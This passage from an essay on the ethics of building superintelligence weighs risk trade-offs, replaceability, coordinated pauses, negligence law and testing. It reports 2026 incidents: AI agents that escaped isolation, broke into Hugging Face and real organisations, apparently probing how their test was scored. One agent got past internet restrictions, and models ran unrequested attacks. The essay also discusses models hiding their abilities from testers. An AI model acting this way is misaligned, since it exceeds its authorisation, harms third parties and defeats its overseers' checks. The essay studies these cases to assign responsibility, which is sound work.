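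Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their argument is much weaker when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it. Suppose humanity will perform ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone. If performing them faster doesn't change the risk of each one, the total risk is the same whether they take ten years or a hundred. Humanity could lower it only by stopping before the last experiment or making the experiments safer. Launching superintelligence is much more like one of these experiments than like ordinary economic growth.

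The argument also assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology no matter how rich they become. The nuclear arms race, which included the world's richest country, supports this objection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result, and they don't oppose regulating risky technologies.

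Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the December 2025 version of their paper that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. That is a good argument against halting technology in general, but it doesn't show that every technology should speed up. In the earlier version, they say that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

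### Would AI lower the other risks?

Binder's model assumes that a successful launch ends every other danger, but an AI system could do what its developers want and still make some dangers worse. Ord warns that language models make it easier for people to learn how to engineer and release pathogens. Very few people want to start a catastrophic pandemic, but the more people who are able to, the more likely one of them will. If AI doubled the risk that Ord estimates for engineered pandemics, it would add more than three percentage points to the risk over the century.

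AI could also make war more likely. A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence might attack before the rival finished building it. Bostrom's hope that AI would help countries avoid war depends on those countries trusting its advice, and they may not trust a system that an enemy built.

Some of these dangers would grow during a pause in developing superintelligence, because people would still have existing AI systems. A defender of an early launch could say that this raises the background risk and so makes the best delay shorter. This argument holds if nothing else can contain the danger, but companies could restrict what existing systems can do in biology.

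### Could safer tools do the same job?

Ord describes several technologies that don't require superintelligence and could protect people from pandemics. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so a laboratory testing wastewater could detect a new pathogen before anyone has symptoms. Better ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light could stop airborne diseases from spreading indoors. These tools work against both natural and engineered pathogens, including ordinary flu, and research on them helps defenders rather than attackers. Vaccine development has also become faster. Experts expected a Covid vaccine to take at least two years, but several were ready within one.

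Narrow tools lower the background risk without creating a new transition risk, so they make it worth waiting longer for superintelligence. If they eliminated the risk from engineered pandemics, Ord's estimate of total non-AI risk would fall from about 9% to 5.6%, and the best waiting time in the example would rise from 24 to 29 years.

Nobody can build a narrow tool against an unforeseen danger, but a general intelligence might recognise one and respond in time. This is the strongest argument for superintelligence here, because unforeseen dangers make up more than a third of Ord's total for non-AI risk. But that part of the total has the least evidence behind it. A developer who relied on this argument would be accepting a serious risk from AI to avoid dangers that nobody can describe, without knowing whether the system could stop them.

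### Putting one danger in place of another

Scientists who do gain-of-function research make pathogens deadlier or more transmissible, often to learn how to prepare for natural outbreaks. Wanting to prevent a pandemic doesn't give them permission to risk starting one. Ord calls these scientists well-meaning but says that pathogens escape from laboratories more often than people realise, and that credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid began with such an escape.

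Creating a danger to remove a greater one is sometimes permissible. A flood-control dam endangers the same people it protects, so building it is easier to justify than running over one person to save five others. Superintelligence is similar, because the AI takeover it risks and the engineered pandemic it might prevent could each kill anyone. If launching it lowered every person's total risk of death, an ex ante contractualist would find it hard to object, even if doing harm is worse than allowing it.

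For people already alive, though, this would justify only a small risk. At Ord's rate, assuming that an existential catastrophe kills everyone, removing all non-AI dangers would give someone with 40 years left about 0.7 extra years on average. That gain would offset an immediate 1.8% chance of death, close to Aaronson's 2%. The justifiable risk would be higher if AI also prevented wars and pandemics short of an existential catastrophe, and lower if it removed only some of the dangers.

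The people who wanted to build the dam would also have to show that cheaper flood walls wouldn't protect the town, and the town would have to decide whether to accept the risk. If the builders' own quarrying had made the floods worse, they couldn't count protection from those floods in the dam's favour. AI companies face the same difficulty when they promise protection from AI-designed pathogens or other people's malicious AI systems, because their own work helps create those dangers.

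## Does it matter that someone else would build it anyway?

An AI company accused of creating these dangers can reply that they would arise anyway. It can argue that if it closed tomorrow, its researchers would join its rivals, and another company would build much the same system a few months later. The claim that if one developer declines to build a system, another will build it instead is called replaceability.

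In its simplest form, the argument is only that abstaining is pointless. AI companies usually go further and claim that abstaining would make everyone less safe, because careful developers would leave AI development to careless ones. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's version, which starts from the condition "if powerful AI is coming regardless". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

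In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains how one company could make its rivals' AI safer as well as its own. Other companies can copy the safety methods it publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works best for the company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

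### George the chemist

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist who has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. By taking the job, George could slow the research down.

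A utilitarian would say that George obviously ought to accept the job. Williams disagrees, because that view makes George as responsible for what his replacement would do as for what he does himself. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, and Williams thinks nobody can reasonably ask him to set it aside whenever other people's plans make that useful.

Williams's objection is more persuasive about George than about an AI company. If the company's work lowered everyone's chance of being killed, the people at risk would have little reason to want its executives to abstain for the sake of their own integrity.

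Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) discusses a scientist who uses the same excuse as George's colleague, and compares it with a similar excuse. To illustrate the second, Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bowl. The next week, feeling guilty, each instead takes one bean from every bowl. Each can now say that no villager will notice what he took, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that we should count even a tiny share of a harm.

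The bandits' excuse fails because each of them adds to the total harm. The scientist's is harder to dismiss, because his refusal may not reduce the harm if an equally able replacement is waiting. Glover replies that a refusal can have side effects, such as encouraging other people to refuse. This is a good reply when the person refusing is prominent. Governments and investors would notice if a leading AI company stopped on grounds of safety, but might not notice if one unknown chemist did.

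Derek Parfit gives a different answer in *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say the man would have died anyway. If that excused them both, nobody would have wronged him. Parfit holds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act makes no difference by itself. He limits the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders.

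The same reasoning applies to two AI companies that would each build the same dangerous system if the other abstained. Neither could make anyone safer by abstaining alone, but they could by abstaining together. On Parfit's view, they impose the risk jointly, and neither can excuse itself by saying that the other would have built the system anyway.

### When replaceability is a good excuse

Suppose a hired killer knows that her client will send someone else if she refuses. If she takes the job, she still commits murder, and her best defence is that refusing wouldn't have saved the victim. A prison doctor who takes a job to keep a sadist from getting it has a much better defence. He treats the prisoners less badly than the sadist would, and they would probably want him to take the job.

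An AI company resembles the doctor if it is safer than the developer it displaces and that developer would otherwise have gone ahead. Like the builders of the dam, it would then protect the same people it endangers. But if the company only matches its rivals' risk and takes the profit for itself, it is more like the killer. The doctor's defence would be much weaker if he had recruited the sadist, and an AI company has a similar problem if its own success drew its rivals into the race.

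Suppose the existing developers carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. A safer company then enters, with a 30% chance of being the first to build the dangerous system. If it is first, the risk is 10%. The total risk is now (0.7 × 20%) + (0.3 × 10%), or 17%, so the company's entry lowers the risk by three percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that is 240 million fewer expected deaths.

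The reduction in risk equals the company's chance of leading multiplied by the difference between its risk and its rivals'. If the company's entry speeds up the race enough to add three percentage points to the total risk, that increase cancels the reduction. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Total risk |
|---|---|
| The safer company stays out | 20% |
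| It enters, with a 30% chance of leading and a 10% risk | 17% |
| Its own risk is really 15% | 18.5% |
| Its risk is 10%, and its example lowers its rivals' risk to 18% | 15.6% |
| Its example has that effect, but its entry also adds three points | 18.6% |
| Its example has no effect, and its entry adds three points | 20% |
| Its system is built as well as a rival's, and the risks are independent | 28% |

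The argument assumes that the safer system replaces a more dangerous one. If a rival builds its own system anyway, as in the last row, people face both risks, and the chance of escaping both is only 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

It also matters whom the company displaces. Suppose the 20% is the average for two rivals that are equally likely to lead, with risks of 12% and 28%. The total risk falls to 14.6% if the newcomer takes its whole 30% chance of leading from the riskier rival, but only to 19.4% if it takes it all from the safer one. A company that competes for safety-minded researchers and customers may well be taking them from the safer rival.

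Hardly any of these quantities can be observed. Release dates and test scores show who is ahead now, but the 30% is a forecast. Nobody can measure the 20% or the 10%, though outside inspectors could check whether the company's safeguards are better than its rivals'. Measuring how much the company sped up the race would require knowing how fast AI would have advanced without it. Some indirect evidence suggests that even work meant to make AI safe may have brought more money into the race. Sterri says in *Automation and Its Discontents* that alignment techniques have arguably been crucial to AI's commercial success. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its answers.

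The company also has a stake in the answer. Several companies could each believe they were the safest, but at most one would be right.

### Is it coming regardless?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, give reasons to think that no one can stop AI for good. A ban would have to protect humanity for thousands of years, so it would have to be an arrangement that the parties have no reason to abandon. Countries would first have to agree that AI threatens humanity's existence. Even then, each would want the benefits of building it, and none could end the race by dropping out. A ban that allowed today's systems but forbade more powerful ones would also have a fuzzy boundary. The alternatives include banning all machine learning, or even programming languages.

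Sterri adds that a weak ban could be dangerous. If it stopped companies from releasing powerful systems but not from developing them, investors could keep funding the research while lobbying against the ban. When the ban ended, companies would suddenly release systems far more capable than any people had used before, which could be riskier than releasing them gradually.

These are serious objections to a permanent ban, but to justify building AI now, a company has to establish the stronger claim that others would build it about as soon and no more safely. Even a ten-year ban could be worthwhile if researchers used the time well.

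Sterri also points out that advanced AI requires enormous investments, which will stop unless investors expect a profit. Whether it gets built therefore depends on what investors, customers and governments decide, and AI companies work hard to persuade all three.

The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If two companies each race only because they expect the other to, both expectations will prove correct, although neither company would have raced alone. The blogger thezvi makes this complaint about the Race to the Top in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic induces other companies to do the same. They may also copy its safety practices, but he thinks even Anthropic's are "woefully inadequate", so copying them would not make up for the added racing.

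Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes industry leaders as agreeing that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Promises can't solve this, because each side gains by breaking them, so someone has to penalize those who do. But if each company would prefer to slow down as long as its rivals did, it mainly needs a way to check that they are slowing down.

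OpenAI's complaint in November 2026 fits the second description. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. But companies have a reason to say such things either way, since a company gives up nothing by promising to slow down if everyone else does.

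Even a company that doesn't blame its rivals can tell itself that its next release hardly matters. Judging releases one at a time hides the total risk, but the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh sees no way for a precautionary principle to determine whether it should be applied to one release or the whole series. Parfit's view suggests considering the whole series, at least when assigning blame, because what matters on that view is whether an act belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

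### From a pledge to pause alone to a call to slow together

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

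The change follows from the replaceability argument. If a careful company falls behind by pausing, less careful ones will lead, and everyone may be in more danger. A company may also do better to withdraw a promise than to break it later. But the new rule doesn't require a company to pause when the race is close, which is also when it is under the most pressure to cut corners. If every company adopted the rule, none would have a duty to stop in a close race.

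In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause frontier development together (Quartz, 2026). The following month, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,200. The letter, as given in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, says that society "may need the option to buy time" but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure". The signatories asked the US government to help develop tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they were not yet asking for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

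By September, some industry leaders sounded more urgent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei's first essay followed within days. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when AI systems were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but he argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk.

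He proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this lets other people check what Anthropic is doing but doesn't slow the company down. That is true, but companies that can't check on one another are unlikely to keep an agreement to slow down, so the first step makes the second more feasible.

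Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. President Trump, however, rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

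On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. OpenAI said its own pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost".

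These delays count against the claim that no company can slow down alone, because two companies did it and stayed in business. They are weaker evidence that a company could survive a long pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delay, since nobody else saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime. But it accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company had already disclosed a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

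### Must a company that can't stop alone work for a joint stop?

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if two companies both race, 18% if only one slows down, and 8% if both do. A company that slows down alone gives up its competitive position to reduce the risk by two percentage points. It can reasonably object that this is a lot to ask for a small gain, but that doesn't excuse it from seeking an agreement, which would reduce the risk by 12 points. Likewise, if two people can lift a beam off a trapped man only together, each must at least call the other over.

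An AI company that defends its work by arguing that others would do it anyway has a similar duty. If it continues only because its rivals would, it should welcome anything that would stop them too. It should state publicly the conditions under which it would stop, let others check that it keeps its word, and support laws that would bind it along with everyone else. It shouldn't lobby against such laws while using their absence as an excuse to continue.

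Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that it might prevent even a coordinated pause for safety. But companies can still ask governments to impose a pause or grant an exemption, so the law doesn't excuse them from trying to bring about a joint pause, though it limits how they can do so.

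Amodei's proposals partly meet this duty. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that they would let the authorities block the training or use of models that failed safety standards. Developers would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has also called for shared limits, and wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

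Yet Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first depends on what others would do. Thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, Anthropic should be working towards one. Otherwise, replaceability is not his main reason for going ahead, and the case for building AI has to rest on its benefits and safety.

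Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Its rivals might well carry on, so he seems to accept that a company should abstain if the danger is great enough, whatever others do. According to Thezvi, Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to find out in time if AI can't be built safely.

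## What must a developer find out before going ahead?

Anthropic has promised to stop if nobody can build AI safely, but it can keep that promise only if it finds out in time. Lawyers are familiar with the questions of how hard a developer must look and what it may do if it still doesn't know, because most people who endanger others don't know whether anyone will get hurt.

### Recklessness and negligence

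The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have drawn on for their criminal laws, defines a reckless person as one who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and a negligent person as one who should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't. In both cases, the person's conduct must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved.

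Developers who have publicly said that AI might kill everyone can't claim to be unaware of the risk, so whether they are reckless depends on whether the risk is substantial and unjustifiable. The Code sets no minimum probability, but takes account of the nature of the risk and the purpose of the act. A surgeon isn't reckless to perform an operation that will probably kill the patient if the patient has no better chance. A 1% chance of killing everyone is surely substantial, even though the same chance of scratching a car would be trivial, so the dispute is mainly about justification.

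Under these definitions, developers seem to benefit from not thinking about the danger. An executive who gives extinction a 10% chance and goes ahead may be reckless, while a rival who never considers it can be at most negligent, which the law usually treats as less serious. The Code partly addresses this. When a crime requires knowledge of a fact, a person counts as knowing it if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it doesn't. This rule can apply to a smuggler who takes care not to look inside a suitcase, but not to a developer who sincerely thinks the danger is science fiction or puts its probability at 1%.

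### What the Hand formula would require

American lawyers often explain negligence with a formula that the judge Learned Hand (1947) applied to a sunken barge in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* In January 1944, the attendant of the barge *Anna C* left it moored in New York Harbor and stayed ashore for 21 hours. The barge broke loose after men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. An attendant on board could have found the leak and called nearby tugs, which had pumps, for help.

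Hand compared three quantities: the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the loss (*L*) and the burden of taking precautions (*B*). An owner who omits a precaution is at fault if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Keeping someone aboard during working hours would have been a small burden in a crowded wartime harbour, so Hand held that the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so *P* is best read as the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability. A safeguard that cut the chance of AI killing everyone by one in a million would save 8,000 expected lives. US agencies put a monetary value on such savings when they assess new rules. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the health department's central figure as $14.1 million per life, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The safeguard would then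 be worth about $113 billion, with a range from $53 billion to $172 billion. The transport department's figure of $14.2 million, from DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), gives almost the same result. At the health department's central figure, a delay that cost $2 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 56 million.

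The official values used in the calculation come from what people would pay to reduce small risks to themselves. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The agency stresses that this isn't what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The calculation also leaves out what people would pay to save their children and everyone else they know, and it puts no value on later generations.

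The values are also American. Kearsley raises them over time in proportion to income. If average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American figure, applying the same rule across countries would make the safeguard worth only about $19 billion. A Kenyan's life would then count for less than a Californian's because the Kenyan is poorer. That is a good reason not to treat willingness to pay as a measure of what a company owes the people it endangers.

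The burden is also hard to calculate. Hand was considering the cost of keeping an attendant on a barge, but delaying AI may harm patients as well as companies. About seven million people die every six weeks, and *B* must include the deaths that the system would have prevented.

Nobody can measure whether a safeguard lowers the risk by one in a million or not at all. Hand didn't put numbers in his formula, and he said that no general rule could determine when an attendant had to be aboard a barge. The formula is still useful for inexpensive precautions, because with this much at stake, a developer has no excuse for skipping one that has a realistic chance of revealing a serious danger.

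### When ignorance is no excuse

In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith considers a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He doesn't know the treatment is dangerous, because he hasn't read the medical journal that explains why. Smith separates the doctor's failure to keep himself informed, which she calls the "benighting act", from the harmful treatment that follows.

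The doctor's ignorance doesn't clear him, because he is to blame for not reading the journal. It is less certain that he is also to blame for the treatment, since he was trying to help. If he isn't, he is no more blameworthy than a colleague who skipped the same journal but had no such baby to treat. This is a version of the problem of moral luck.

Still, no doctor can read every journal. Not knowing something is blameworthy only if a person had reason to look and could have found out with reasonable effort. Gideon Rosen, another philosopher, goes further and argues that people are to blame for failing to look only if they knew they ought to, or if they didn't know because they had earlier knowingly failed in a duty. This would excuse too many people, such as a father who never thinks to check whether the gate to the swimming pool is shut. But it wouldn't excuse the heads of the leading AI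 companies, who have known since at least 2023, when they signed the statement on extinction, that they ought to look.

A developer that looks for signs of danger must also take seriously what it finds. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is no longer seaworthy. He talks himself out of his doubts, partly by reflecting that it has come home safely from many voyages, and sends it to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. He sincerely believed that the ship was safe, but Clifford says he had no right to that belief, because he got it by stifling his doubts instead of having the ship inspected. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it inferred that its next model was safe because earlier, weaker ones had been.

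### The Trinity test

The physicists who feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere did investigate the danger. Häggström says their report came before the first test, Trinity, but Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote it in August 1946, after the test on 16 July 1945. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier, unpublished report in 1943, so physicists had studied the danger before the test. We can't tell from the 1946 report exactly how confident they were at the time of the test.

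The 1946 report used a good method. Where the physicists were unsure of a value, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. They still found that heated air would lose energy through radiation faster than nuclear reactions could supply it. Teller had admitted in October 1945 that the risk was greater at the time of Trinity, because the physicists' conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood showed that no nuclear explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans.

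The evidence about what risk the physicists accepted is too poor to serve as a precedent for AI. The figure often given is three in a million, which Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces to a 1959 magazine article by Pearl Buck. Buck's article describes it as a limit set by Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who would go ahead only if the calculated chance was lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Compton's figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, publicly denied the larger figure. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, three in a million would have meant 6,900 expected deaths, and one in three million about 770.

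The physicists noticed a possible danger and investigated it with a well-tested theory, so they weren't negligent. They also kept the decision to themselves, which is harder to defend. In March 1946, before a planned underwater test, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that outsiders would see a very weak case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe.

AI developers are less able to investigate the risk than the physicists were. The physicists understood the forces between atomic nuclei well enough to calculate what would happen in conditions nobody had created. No comparable theory predicts what a new AI model will do, so developers rely mainly on testing it.

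### Can tests show that a model is safe?

Häggström gives three reasons why tests can't show that a model is safe. First, developers can run only a finite number of tests, while users will put the model in situations nobody thought of. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, people kept discovering new abilities in it for months. Second, a model that can tell when it is being tested might hide its abilities or intentions. Developers can then trust the results only if they already know the model won't deceive them, which is part of what the tests were supposed to establish. Third, developers have to run a model to test it, so the tests themselves can be dangerous. A highly persuasive model, for example, might manipulate its testers.

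The first objection applies to every product. No series of test flights covers everything that could happen to an aircraft, but engineers also understand what keeps the wings attached. The objection is more serious for AI because developers don't understand their models that well. The second objection is the strongest, but tests are still useful because a failure reveals a danger, even if a pass wouldn't show that the model was safe.

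Developers can reply that they don't treat a passed test as proof. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it applied the safeguards for "High" cyber capability as a precaution. In August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company couldn't rule out the next level, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Taking precautions against dangers that tests can't rule out is a good answer to the first objection, but only a partial answer to the second, because a deceptive model might make testers think they had ruled a danger out.

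Developers could also search more systematically for what might go wrong. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't methodically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that traces how a system's abilities could lead to harm. Assessors then place each risk within a broad band, instead of giving a precise probability, and record their assumptions. This can't reveal every danger, but a company that hasn't tried it would struggle to claim that a danger it would have revealed was unforeseeable.

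### What OpenAI and Anthropic knew in 2026

Häggström published his third objection in August 2025, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had made the same point that January. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

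METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

OpenAI knew beforehand that its agents might be good at hacking, since it was testing their hacking ability. It was negligent if it assumed without adequate checks that their isolation would hold, and reckless if it knew the isolation was weak and ran the test anyway.

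On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The tests dated back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic's responsibility depends partly on when it learned of the breaches. A company that discovers such a breach should warn its rivals quickly, and a warning in the spring might have led OpenAI to check its own barriers before July.

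OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

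By September, OpenAI had reason to expect this, because the July attack had shown that its agents might get past barriers. Continuing to train them behind a weak one was therefore closer to recklessness than the original mistake was. But stopping counts in the company's favour, because recklessness means disregarding a known risk.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear case of a developer finding a problem before release. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

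The record of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is more mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute reported this on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. The public version has the safeguards, but if OpenAI knew of the result before the release, it needed strong evidence that the safeguards would work.

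### Who has to prove what?

Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers. There are good reasons for this, since developers choose to create the risk, profit from taking it and know the most about their systems.

Nobody can prove that a catastrophe is impossible, so it would be fairer to require critics to give a credible reason for concern first, and then require the developer to answer it. Under this rule, Otto Rössler's fear of the particle collider would have been either rejected as not credible or answered, because physicists could point out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth with at least as much energy for billions of years. AI critics have already given a credible reason for concern, since developers themselves say that the danger is real.

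The answer doesn't have to be a proof, but it has to allow for the possibility that the developer's reasoning is wrong. In "Probing the Improbable" (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg express the total risk as

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed),

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the argument for safety. If a developer calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the real risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated figure. Such errors do happen. In 1954, American physicists exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react.

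A developer may stop investigating when the likely benefit of learning more no longer justifies the delay. Suppose another month of testing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a hidden fault that would otherwise have a 1 in 100 chance of killing all eight billion people. The month of testing would save 80,000 lives in expectation. If releasing the system a month earlier would save 10,000 lives, the developer should keep testing. If it would save five million, as it might if the system could prevent every death, then by this calculation the developer should stop testing. A developer that has learned all it can and still puts the risk of extinction at 1% has found that the system is dangerous, and having finished its tests doesn't justify releasing it.

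A developer can meet the burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain already requires safety cases from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. OpenAI has proposed making them before training, to address dangers that arise before a model is ready for release. But before training there is no finished model to test, so the argument has to depend largely on the barriers around the model and on what developers learned from earlier models. OpenAI's barriers failed in July. Someone other than the developer should therefore look for flaws in the argument before training begins.

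## Is the company responsible, or the people in it?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because the barriers around them failed. Particular people designed those barriers, judged them strong enough and started the test. Philosophers disagree about whether OpenAI itself can deserve blame for such a failure, or whether only those people can.

### Can a company deserve blame?

Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that a company can itself be morally responsible. A company has a chart of who decides what, and rules that determine when a decision counts as the company's own. On his account, when staff follow those rules, the company acts for its own reasons, which may differ from theirs. A manager might vote to release an AI model because she wants a bonus, while the company releases it because the model passed the tests required by company policy.

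Christian List and Philip Pettit give a stronger argument in *Group Agency* (2011), where they show that a group can adopt a position that most of its members reject. In one of Pettit's examples, workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. An AI company's board could face the same problem. Suppose three directors agree that they should launch a model only if its safeguards will prevent misuse and it will stay under human control.

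| Director | Will the safeguards prevent misuse? | Will the model stay under control? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

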